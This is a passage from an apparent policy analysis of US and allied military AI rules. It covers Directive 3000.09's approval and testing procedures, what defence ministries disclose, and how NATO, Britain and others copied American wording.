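In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence policy bill that would give the office the additional job of checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. Liang, who described the draft in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), thought its path through Congress was uncertain.

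By the end of July 2026, the office had also taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress had demanded an explanation. In their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they point out that the law requires an unclassified version of each report. The reports were some of the best public evidence foreign governments had of whether the Pentagon really tests its weapons.

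### The guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software"

The Department of War's main answer to the problem of speed is *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat software as "never done" and treat testing and security checks as "continuous activities, not final gates". They should automate those checks as far as they can and run them with every change to the code. Commanders and managers should delegate decisions to "the lowest practical level". The instruction covers everything from software embedded in equipment to commercial subscriptions, but exempts research and early prototypes until they move into acquisition or use.

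If an update arrives every two weeks, a single large trial at the end of development is useless, and only automated tests can produce hundreds of results in time. Testers must therefore accept automated results and data from systems in use, if someone has validated them and they resemble real operations closely enough. Developers must still arrange periodic, independent government tests of cybersecurity.

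The instruction also has rules for AI-generated code. As Harper reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026), developers must treat this code as "unverified input" and review it as they would code written by a person. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Project teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

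Whether this makes weapons safer depends largely on who validates the automated evidence. The instruction gives the test office a leading role in adapting test methods to continuous updates and in running operational evaluations alongside development. If Congress granted the administration's request, the office would have to do this new work with a third of its 2026 budget.

### What speed does to transparency

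A rival that reads a published description of a weapon wants to know how the weapon behaves now. If the software changes every 14 days, an annual report is 26 versions behind by the time the next one appears, and a monthly report can be two behind.

The rival also can't see the changes. Satellites can photograph a new missile silo, but two patrol drones with the same airframe look identical even if one waits for an operator's permission to fire and the other does not. A government could publish an accurate account of its drones and change their software the next day. The rival knows this, so it may discount the account even when it is still true.

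General guidance also goes out of date, though more slowly. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must now review every year, defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do without an operator. Bondar and Mande complain that people still apply the definition to drones and munitions and overlook the software that commands them. If they are right, that software could fall outside the rules even as it becomes the most important weapon in a drone force.

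The best response is to publish rules about process instead of systems. A statement such as "this drone never attacks without an operator's approval" may be false after the next update, but a rule that any change to target selection must pass a full set of trials and get a named official's approval can stay in force through many updates, including ones that nobody foresaw. The Pentagon's requirement that a human approve AI-generated changes to safety functions is a rule of this kind. It doesn't mention any particular model or weapon, so it will still make sense when both have changed.

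A rival learns less from process rules, however, because two militaries could follow the same approval procedure and field very different drones. Somebody also has to decide which updates the rule covers, and a team in a hurry can label a retrained model a minor patch. Delegation makes this harder to follow from outside, because a reader can't tell from the phrase "lowest practical level" who makes the decision.

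A process rule can also stay the same while the staff who carry it out are cut. The test office's legal duties did not change in May 2025, but within a month it had lost two-thirds of the civilian posts that GAO counted. A foreign analyst who read only the rules would have missed this. The analyst could have learned more from the office's staffing, its budget and the number of programmes it oversees. These figures change far more slowly than software and do not reveal how a weapon works.

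## What a military can disclose, from principles to test results

A test office's staffing and budget are a small part of what a defence ministry could publish about its AI. Disclosures could range from a page of principles to the code that selects a weapon's targets. The claim in premise 5 that the benefits of disclosure outweigh its drawbacks depends on how much the ministry publishes.

### Seven levels of disclosure

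| What a government publishes | What a rival learns | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Which values officials want people to associate with their forces | Almost nothing, unless conduct visibly differs |
| Binding policy | Which weapons the rules cover and what officials must do | Some freedom of action, because critics can quote the rules |
| Approval process | Who decides, when, and on what criteria | Little, though a rival can guess how long approval takes |
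| Test standards | How much evidence a weapon needs before it enters service | A rival can estimate how reliable the weapon is |
| Results and incidents | How well weapons work and where they fail | Weaknesses that an enemy can exploit, and embarrassment |
| Numbers and types in service | What it would face in a war | Surprise, and perhaps a matching build-up |
| Technical details | How to copy, jam or deceive the weapon | Much of the weapon's military value |

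Published principles and rules are easy to find. One of the five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, "governable", commits it to being able to switch off AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A rival learns little from this, since any military would say it wanted that ability. Directive 3000.09 is binding policy, and it also sets out an approval process and some test standards.

Published test results are scarcer, now that the Pentagon's test office has taken its annual reports off its website. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the Senate's draft defence policy bill would have the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. That would not by itself make the information public, so foreign governments might never see the bill's incident repository, which Liang described.

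Marijan notes that some nuclear powers have disclosed how many delivery systems and roughly how many warheads they have. Figures for military AI are patchy. The Pentagon has announced that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months of its launch. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

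Publishing a number does not always reassure rivals. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai repeated the GenAI.mil figure and took the wider use of such tools as a sign of Washington's "persistent emphasis" on deployment speed.

Outsiders can fill some gaps from budgets. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, counted at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016. The total could be far larger, because the count excludes secret programmes and those whose use of AI is unclear. Outsiders learn less from contracts. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems, and Senator Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" of the terms.

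No government appears to have published the targeting software of a weapon in service, and it is hard to see why one would. Manufacturers often say more about their weapons than defence ministries do. The American company Anduril, for instance, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who can step in if the drone goes wrong. But this is advertising, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that contractors tend to use whatever terms win contracts.

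A rival that fears a race to the bottom mainly wants to know how thoroughly the other side tests, so standards and results matter more to it than a count of drones. Standards are much safer to disclose than results. If an army announced that it required 299 failure-free trials of a guidance system, an enemy would learn that the system probably fails in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, but not how to make it fail. If the army also published that nine of its twelve failures in earlier trials had happened in fog, the enemy would know to wait for fog. A ministry could avoid this by publishing only totals, such as the number of incidents it investigated in a year.

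### How Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy

The United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty to restrict them. The Pentagon replaced its 2012 directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026, to be finished within 90 days.

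The 2023 directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how advanced their software is. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and it counts as "operator-supervised" if an operator can intervene and stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, but it may find and track possible targets, rank them and choose when to fire.

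A drone sent to attack one column of enemy tanks on one road is semi-autonomous because that column is a specific target group. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

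The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "a flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment means that people decide more broadly how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It doesn't require someone to steer the weapon or approve each shot.

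The phrase's flexibility has a practical justification. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles cannot approve each interception, while a pilot attacking a building usually has time to think. But a foreign reader can't tell from it what the Pentagon would refuse to field. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides.

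Officials have also described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. Publishing the directive has the benefit of letting anyone check the official's statement against it, though the result in this case is not reassuring.

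### Testing rules without a pass mark

The services must test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". They must run repeated cyber tests and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI with new data. After a weapon passes its first operational tests, any further change requires new testing to check that critical safety features still work.

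A rival can learn from the Department of Defense's directive what the Pentagon tests for, but not how well a weapon has to perform. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving a level. It assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains no such thresholds. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a drone needs 14 failure-free trials or 299.

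The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testers to examine every new "operating state" that an update introduced, such as a new search mode. The 2023 rules provide for this testing "as directed by" the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. This gives the director's office more discretion, which may be sensible when updates are frequent. The change has become more important because the office has since lost about half its civilian posts.

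### Who has to approve a weapon

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval on top of the ordinary purchasing rules. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials must confirm seven points each time. Before development, these include that the design keeps attacks within the time and area commanders intend, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

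An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. A process rule like this can remain in place through frequent software updates, though the word "substantially" gives whoever applies it wide discretion.

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

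- semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and that target only equipment;
- non-lethal systems that use no physical force, such as jammers, against equipment.

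Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, explained in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* that the directive also does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. That left out the most advanced autonomous projects of the time, including the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ships.

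The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The 2023 waiver clause dropped a 2012 exception that kept waivers from covering the legal review. But the services must still carry out legal reviews under a separate paragraph, and a waiver does not lift that requirement or the testing rules. A waiver removes only the senior officials' check that this work has been done. Congress must now receive notice of each waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

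### What changed in 2023

A Department of Defense official called the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change". The new version added the AI principles, a flow chart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to advise on the reviews. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group would gather information for the senior officials and that the approval requirements had not changed.

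The 2023 directive did widen the exemptions. In 2012 a supervised system could skip review if it defended a crewed base or vehicle. The new version extends this to networked defences, in which the weapon can be far from the place it protects. It also exempts weapons that defend drones, and this exemption isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He said a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and use it on any tanks it met, even though, as the article pointed out, enemy tanks usually have people inside.

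The 2012 directive also barred armed drones that lost radio contact from selecting new targets by themselves, unless the drones had been through senior review. The 2023 directive doesn't repeat this, but the effect is probably similar, because a drone designed to select targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and so no longer counts as semi-autonomous.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure gave "a green light" to project managers, who now knew which criteria they had to meet. Scharre agreed that the old directive had not explained how to get a weapon reviewed. Foreign readers can therefore disagree about whether the same document shows restraint or preparation.

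Human Rights Watch made several criticisms of the wording, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered some of them at a briefing on 30 January 2023. The new version replaces "shall" with "will", which Human Rights Watch considered weaker. The official said the change only followed the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

Human Rights Watch also objected to the removal of the word "control" from several places. The official replied that people had kept asking how control differed from judgment, and that dropping the word was cleaner. Human Rights Watch's example was a deleted reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", such as hackers. The 2023 directive still covers interference by unauthorised parties, so this deletion changed little.

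A third dispute concerned "unintended engagement", the kind of accident that the directive is meant to prevent. The definition used to cover force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets and now covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording would exclude indirect harm, while the official said that it was meant to broaden the definition. The fear looks overstated, because Human Rights Watch's quotation omits the definition's last clause, which includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

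A stronger criticism is that the 2023 directive calls for testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected, but doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. In 2012 testing was supposed to "ensure" this. The new wording is more realistic, since no number of trials can guarantee that a weapon won't fail. Human Rights Watch also called for limits on the waiver and openness about the reviews.

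### The secrecy of the reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The news site concluded that either no project had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Since then the Pentagon has disclosed less. In January 2023 a reporter asked whether any weapon had been through the 2012 process, and the official at the briefing said he could not comment on individual systems.

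For months, the Pentagon gave reporters the same answer about its reviews of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a spokesperson would not say whether any such weapon had been assessed or whether silence was official policy, and gave no explicit reason. A senior Pentagon expert said in August 2023 that the new process had started but that the details were "not unclassified".

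The Pentagon has a sensible reason for refusing to say whether any particular weapon has been reviewed. If officials denied that nine weapons had been reviewed and declined to comment on a tenth, people would conclude that the tenth had been. But without naming any system, the Pentagon could still publish how many weapons officials had reviewed over five years and how many they had rejected. A rejection would be better evidence that the rules are enforced than anything in the directive. A total of one or two might still reveal something, but the Pentagon could publish it a few years late.

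Congress gets more information than foreign governments do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary of defense must send the congressional defence committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Foreign governments have only the rules and what they can infer from them. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but finds no direct statement from the Pentagon that it isn't using them.

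### One munition's path through the process

Suppose the US Army wants a new loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. This one would attack mobile missile launchers. While its radio link works, an operator picks the target from live video. If jamming cuts the link, the munition picks a launcher by itself, within an area the operator marked before launch.

The jamming mode makes the munition an autonomous weapon, even if operators rarely use it. No exemption applies, because the munition attacks instead of defending, is lethal, and can't be supervised once the link is down, so the Army must obtain both senior approvals. Before development, the officials would ask how the munition tells a launcher from a fuel truck and whether it aborts its attack if it finds nothing in the marked area. The Army would then test it against jamming and decoys. Before fielding,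 the officials would check that the tests were realistic, that engineers could quickly correct bad behaviour, and that the Army had a way to notice when conditions had changed.

Two years later, engineers retrain the munition to attack radars as well. This changes its set of targets, so it may need both approvals again. The project team can ask the working group whether the change is large enough to require them.

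The Army could also switch off the jamming mode and call the munition semi-autonomous. Something similar may already happen with Anduril's Altius. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision to attack, although the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. A dormant mode triggers a review only if officials think someone "intended" the weapon to use it.

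| Stage | What an outsider could learn | What an outsider could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The definitions, and perhaps the maker's description of the drone | Whether the jamming mode exists, and how officials classified it |
| Approval before development | Which three officials must agree, and what they check | Whether they reviewed it, and what they decided |
| Testing | The kinds of test that the Army must run | The number of trials, the pass mark and the results |
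| Approval before fielding | Which officials must agree, and that a waiver is possible | Whether the munition passed or received a waiver |
| Retraining | That a substantial change needs new approvals | Whether anyone judged this change to be substantial |
| Combat | What the munition hit, from wreckage or video | Whether the operator or the software chose the target |

The problem in the last row arose after a 2021 UN report discussed the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that attacked convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded from the report that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

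### Transparent to whom

Marijan found that governments mean different things when they promise "transparent" military AI. Some mean disclosing how they test and evaluate systems, while others mean that their own commanders understand the systems well enough to step in when something goes wrong. Marijan thinks militaries are more likely to volunteer for the second kind of transparency, because it reveals nothing to an enemy. A foreign reader may expect more of the kind of information in the table's right-hand column than the government intends to disclose.

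The United States seems to have used "transparency" in both senses. The political declaration it led in 2023 uses the narrower one. In March 2024, American diplomats at the Geneva talks called the forum "uniquely valuable" for promoting transparency, and Marijan suggests they seemed to mean openness between states.

A military can also have one kind of openness and none of the other. An army could give its operators a screen that shows exactly why a drone chose a target and never tell another government that the drone exists. Another army could publish all its test standards for a neural network that its own engineers can't explain. If the network reliably met those standards, a rival would have more reason to be reassured by the second army.

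Operators don't always need full explanations. Marijan cites the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, who argues that a commander mainly has to know when a system will work and when it won't. For an Israeli colonel quoted in the same study, it was sometimes enough to trace the critical steps of a decision without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. This kind of knowledge comes largely from testing, and a military could share some of it with other states. But Marijan doesn't expect states to share how they certify systems for new conditions, and doesn't expect outside bodies to do the certifying in the near term.

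Directive 3000.09 uses "transparent" only to mean transparent to the department's own staff. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain a weapon's technology and data, which must also be transparent to them. It also changed "traceable feedback" to operators into "transparent feedback". That same year, the department would not tell reporters whether any weapon had needed a senior review, though it had answered that question in 2019.

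## How one military's published rules spread to others

Premise 3 is that published rules spread and may become a norm. This depends on militaries copying each other's rules, and another military can copy the Pentagon's review procedure without knowing how often the Pentagon uses it. Several American allies now have guidance that closely resembles the American texts. It is harder to show that the American texts caused the resemblance, or that the rules are spreading to the states most likely to race each other.

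### From one country's rule to a norm

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread. A norm emerges when committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments to adopt it. After a tipping point, it cascades. Other governments then need much less persuasion at home to adopt it, because they care about their standing among their peers. Finally, states internalise the norm, and lawyers and officials follow it out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it.

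| Stage | Evidence that would show it | Military AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A few militaries publish rules and urge others to follow | Clearly under way |
| Cascade | Many militaries adopt similar rules within a few years, and those without rules feel they must explain why | Some signs among American allies |
| Internalisation | Officers learn the rules in training, buyers write them into contracts, and breaking them damages careers | Early steps in Britain |

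Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of all states, but added that some states matter more than others. A norm against landmines, for example, needs the support of countries that make them.

By that measure, military AI still fell well short in early 2023. For the UNIDIR study *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, Anand and Deng (2023) searched for official AI principles in 193 countries and found 26 countries whose principles did not rule out defence use, fewer than half of the about 64 needed to make a third. Twelve were in the UN's Western group, eleven were in its Asia-Pacific group, and none were in Africa. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had written principles specifically for defence. France, Australia and Canada had other documents, such as road maps and ethical risk guidelines.

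Of the 26 countries, 25 had a principle against bias and 19 had one on human oversight, judgment or control. Only five had one on international cooperation, which Anand and Deng defined partly as avoiding "a malicious arms race".

About 60 states, close to a third of the world's total, have since endorsed the American-led Political Declaration. But a foreign ministry can endorse a declaration without the defence ministry changing any procedures, so a rule that a state writes for its own forces is stronger evidence that a norm is spreading.

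### How closely the texts match

The Pentagon's 2020 principles require its staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI. NATO published six principles in October 2021, and its principle on responsibility contains the same phrase. The two principles on reliability are almost as close in wording. The Pentagon wants AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and NATO wants "explicit, well-defined use cases". Both call for testing throughout a system's life, the Pentagon for "safety, security, and effectiveness" and NATO for "safety, security, and robustness". Under governability, both require "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

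NATO also has a separate principle of lawfulness, which the American list lacks, although the Pentagon accepts elsewhere that the law applies to its AI. NATO kept all six principles when it revised its strategy in July 2024.

Britain, one of America's closest allies, published its own five principles in 2022 and turned them into detailed instructions in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. But it has not followed the United States on the most disputed phrase in the field. British policy rests on "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the American delegation to the Geneva talks refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

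The two policies may differ less in practice than in wording. Neither requires a person to approve every shot. JSP 936 also has no list of forbidden systems, because the ministry judges a system by how it works and expects that developers could make most concepts acceptable by changing their design or use.

The two countries differ more in how they decide who must approve a system. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons and requires senior officials to approve most autonomous ones. JSP 936 covers nearly all defence AI, including language models in personnel departments. Under JSP 936, the level of approval depends on the ethical risk, so a recruiting tool could need more senior approval in Britain than some weapons do. An organisation can approve its own project if the risk is minor, but a project with a critical risk needs approval from one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally,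 from ministers.

Other governments have taken parts of this approach and left others out:

| Country | Published guidance | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| France | Defence AI road map (2019); ethics committee opinion on lethal autonomy (2021) | The committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under human command |
| Singapore | Four preliminary defence principles (2021) | Resistance to hostile interference is a principle in its own right |
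| India | Framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces (2024) | It concentrates on the qualities of a system, such as reliability, security and fairness |
| Japan | Guidelines for research on defence equipment that uses AI (2025) | Officials sort projects by risk, and may not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| Australia | Research report on ethical AI in defence (2021); defence AI policy (2026) | The policy requires lawfulness, "values-based principles" and proportionate controls |

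South Korea has been more visible for hosting the REAIM summits than for publishing military rules. In 2023 Anand and Deng listed only civil documents for it: a national AI strategy and a privacy checklist. By 2026, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues) counted it among the states with policies on responsible AI, along with Australia, Britain and the United States.

### Copying, common law or fashion

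Militaries could have written similar texts because they copied each other, because they are subject to the same laws, or because many large organisations were writing AI principles around 2020.

Law explains part of the overlap. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compared seven sets of principles with the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A commander can hardly do so with a weapon that is unreliable or that nobody understands. Two defence ministries that had never read each other's papers might therefore both ask for reliable AI that its users understand.

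The law explains much less about governability. Liivoja found no rule that directly matches it, although some existing duties are similar. An AI system that tended to cause friendly fire, for instance, would not violate the law of armed conflict but would fail the governability principle. So NATO and the Pentagon both require an off switch in nearly the same words probably because NATO's drafters worked from the American text.

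NATO more or less confirms that it drew on the Pentagon's list. It says it developed its principles "based on Allied approaches" and notes that some members already had their own. In Anand and Deng's survey, the only members with principles written for defence were the United States and Britain, and Britain published its set eight months after NATO's. The drafters could have used other documents from France and Canada, but those would not explain why NATO's principles contain whole phrases from the Pentagon's list.

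The source of Singapore's terms is harder to trace. Liivoja notes that they mirror those of the United States, Britain and NATO. Singapore's defence minister announced them on 12 October 2021, ten days before NATO published its strategy, so if Singapore borrowed from a published military text, that text was probably American. But "reliable", "robust" and "safe" were also standard words in civilian AI policy by then, and Singapore could easily have taken them from there.

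In Britain's case, the evidence points to NATO's influence. JSP 936 describes the ministry's principles as "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's, and none of the 13 entries in its reference list is American. Britain also has a principle of human-centricity, which requires officials to assess a system's effects on everyone it touches, including its targets. Neither the Pentagon nor NATO has an equivalent. Liivoja traces the idea to general AI governance and gives a 2019 Japanese government document as an example. Military rules can evidently come from civilian ones, and from countries other than the United States.

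The United States may also have borrowed wording from NATO. The Pentagon promised in 2020 to take "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, and NATO changed this to "proactive steps". The Political Declaration uses NATO's version, though a senior Pentagon official quoted by Defense and Munitions described the declaration as building on American policy.

Principles against bias are probably popular because they are in fashion. Anand and Deng found AI principles at eleven international organisations, including the World Health Organization and the Council of Europe, and only two of the sets were about defence. Defence ministries seem to have picked up the concern about bias from hiring and lending, where it is familiar. Similar texts will also become weaker evidence of copying, because governments that follow UNIDIR's guidelines will produce similar strategies even if none of them has read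 the Pentagon's.

The most widely copied American text may be Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon. Hepworth and colleagues call it the most commonly cited definition and say that states around the world have adopted similar wording. A shared definition makes policies easier to compare, but it doesn't commit governments to restraint, such as limiting how many autonomous weapons they build.

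### Alliances, contracts and borrowed tools

Allies have a practical reason to adopt each other's rules. If one navy's software identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and passes the warning to a ship from another country, that ship's crew needs to know how far to trust the warning. NATO says its principles are meant partly to support interoperability, and it treats them as a baseline for its members.

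NATO has been slower to turn its AI principles into anything a tester could use. In October 2022 NATO (2022) announced a review board to help members put the principles into practice, and in February 2023 it began work on a certification standard, according to NATO LibGuides' *NATO News*. The 2024 strategy added plans for an alliance-wide testing network and for "measurable steps" through NATO's defence planning process, in which allies agree on the forces each should provide. A member that fell behind could then come under pressure from its allies without any public criticism. Outsiders would find this hard to follow. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO released only a summary with few details when it announced the revision.

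The AI Partnership for Defense extends this cooperation beyond NATO. Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace organisation, lists 13 members, including Australia, Israel, Japan and South Korea, and reports that the group aims to set global standards for AI in defence. Ploughshares thinks the group's norms are likely to shape wider standards, though its members are all either the United States or American allies and close partners.

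A military's purchasing rules can affect companies in countries that have signed no agreement on military AI. Before British forces use AI developed abroad, a senior officer responsible for AI must be satisfied that it meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance. An American company that wants to sell the British army vehicle-recognition software would have to provide evidence for that statement, and it might then offer the same evidence to other customers. The duty is weaker when Britain exports AI, because the officer only "should" check, "as far as possible", that the buyer will use it in line with British policy.

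Investors can set conditions too. The NATO Innovation Fund invests allied governments' money in technology start-ups, and it appends NATO's principles to its responsible investment strategy (NIF, 2026). The effect of such conditions depends on the contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* suggests that JSP 936's rules on monitoring AI in service do not yet translate into concrete terms for suppliers.

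A military's standards can also spread through software it shares with partners. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner country's AI. The officer asks a legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, Australia's March 2026 policy does not answer this question, and in practice Australian commanders work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

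If that is right, an ally can take on American practice through the software without adopting an American rule, even where the software differs from what the Pentagon has published. If American engineers removed a safeguard from the tool, Australian users would lose it too. The author wants staff colleges to teach officers about the authority to approve AI-recommended strikes, and suggests that legal advisers ask five questions before each strike, including whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit it, regardless of the partner's standard. Lawyers from two countries working on the same strike would learn each other's rules this way and might notice where they conflict.

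The Lieber Institute article goes further, asserting that the American position on human judgment shapes allied doctrine and rules of engagement, but it gives no example of an ally that changed either. The Australian case makes the claim plausible, but the British insistence on "control" gives reason to doubt that it applies to every ally.

### Whether adoption changed anything in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes what happened after Britain adopted its rules. It reports that by October 2025, all 17 of the ministry's component organisations, from the Royal Navy to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had named a senior officer responsible for AI. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had updated their internal policies in response to JSP 936.

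The rules are beginning to be internalised, since people now have jobs and training courses that would not exist without them. The ministry describes implementation as "at a formative stage". Its organisations' biggest difficulty was finding enough qualified staff, and they also wanted more consistent contract terms. When the ministry issued JSP 936, it warned that many supporting tools were unfinished and that the requirements were in many ways an "ideal end state".

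The 2025 report is also the ministry's summary of what its own organisations said about themselves. It names no system that anyone redesigned, delayed or rejected because of the rules. One well-documented example of such a change would be better evidence of safer weapons than 17 appointments. The principles behind JSP 936 are Britain's own, so success there would show that a published rule can change the military that adopts it, but not how much the United States influenced Britain.

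### What China and Russia have published

China submitted a position paper on military AI to the Geneva talks in December 2021. Some of the paper would fit easily into a NATO document. In it, China calls on states to keep weapons under human control, make AI safer and more reliable, train operators and hold people responsible for what the systems do. China also asks states, and major powers in particular, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI or use it to pursue hegemony. This request has no counterpart in any American text and is obviously aimed at the United States.

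The paper sets out a diplomatic position addressed to all countries. It doesn't give Chinese officers rules on whose approval a new drone needs or how it should be tested. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control likewise treats military AI as a subject for international governance. Foreign readers can learn from these papers what China wants other states to accept, but very little about how the Chinese military tests its own systems.

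China's earlier position on autonomous weapons is a reason to read the wording closely. In 2018 it publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria it proposed technologically and logically implausible. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so the ban would not have covered a drone with an off switch, even if the drone chose its targets freely.

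Anand and Deng counted China among their 26 countries because its civil AI principles did not exclude defence. They omitted Russia because its code of ethics for AI rules out military use.

Russia has come closer than China to describing rules for its own forces. In 2023 it gave the Geneva talks an outline of its defence ministry's concept for weapons that use AI. The outline commits the armed forces to human control and respect for international law. It also serves a diplomatic purpose, because it supports Russia's argument in Geneva that existing law is sufficient without a new treaty. Its commitments are too general for a foreign government to check whether Russian forces follow them in Ukraine.

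China and Russia may have taken some of this language from Western texts, but the 2021 and 2023 papers are weak evidence of it because all sides already shared a vocabulary from years of negotiation in Geneva. In 2019 the parties to the CCW, including China, Russia and the United States, endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for the use of weapons.

### Whether it helps if only allies copy

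The clearest cases of copying are between the United States and its allies, which were never likely to race each other. The two-state game depends on how likely each rival thinks the other is to be careful. If Norway adopts NATO's principles, that does not make the Chinese military more careful or give the Pentagon a new reason to think it is. On Finnemore and Sikkink's account, China and Russia correspond to the countries that make landmines, and no number of small allies can make up for their absence.

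Adoption by allies has some value of its own. Several allies operate close to a rival, and a Japanese patrol boat with badly tested software could collide with a Chinese ship as easily as an American one could. Better testing by Japan makes that less likely. Allies may also make the country that wrote the rules slower to relax them. If the Pentagon relaxed its testing, British officers would still have to confirm that American AI met British policy before using it, which would give American suppliers a commercial reason to keep testing. The Australian example is evidence against this effect, and the outcome would probably depend on how badly the ally wanted the tool.

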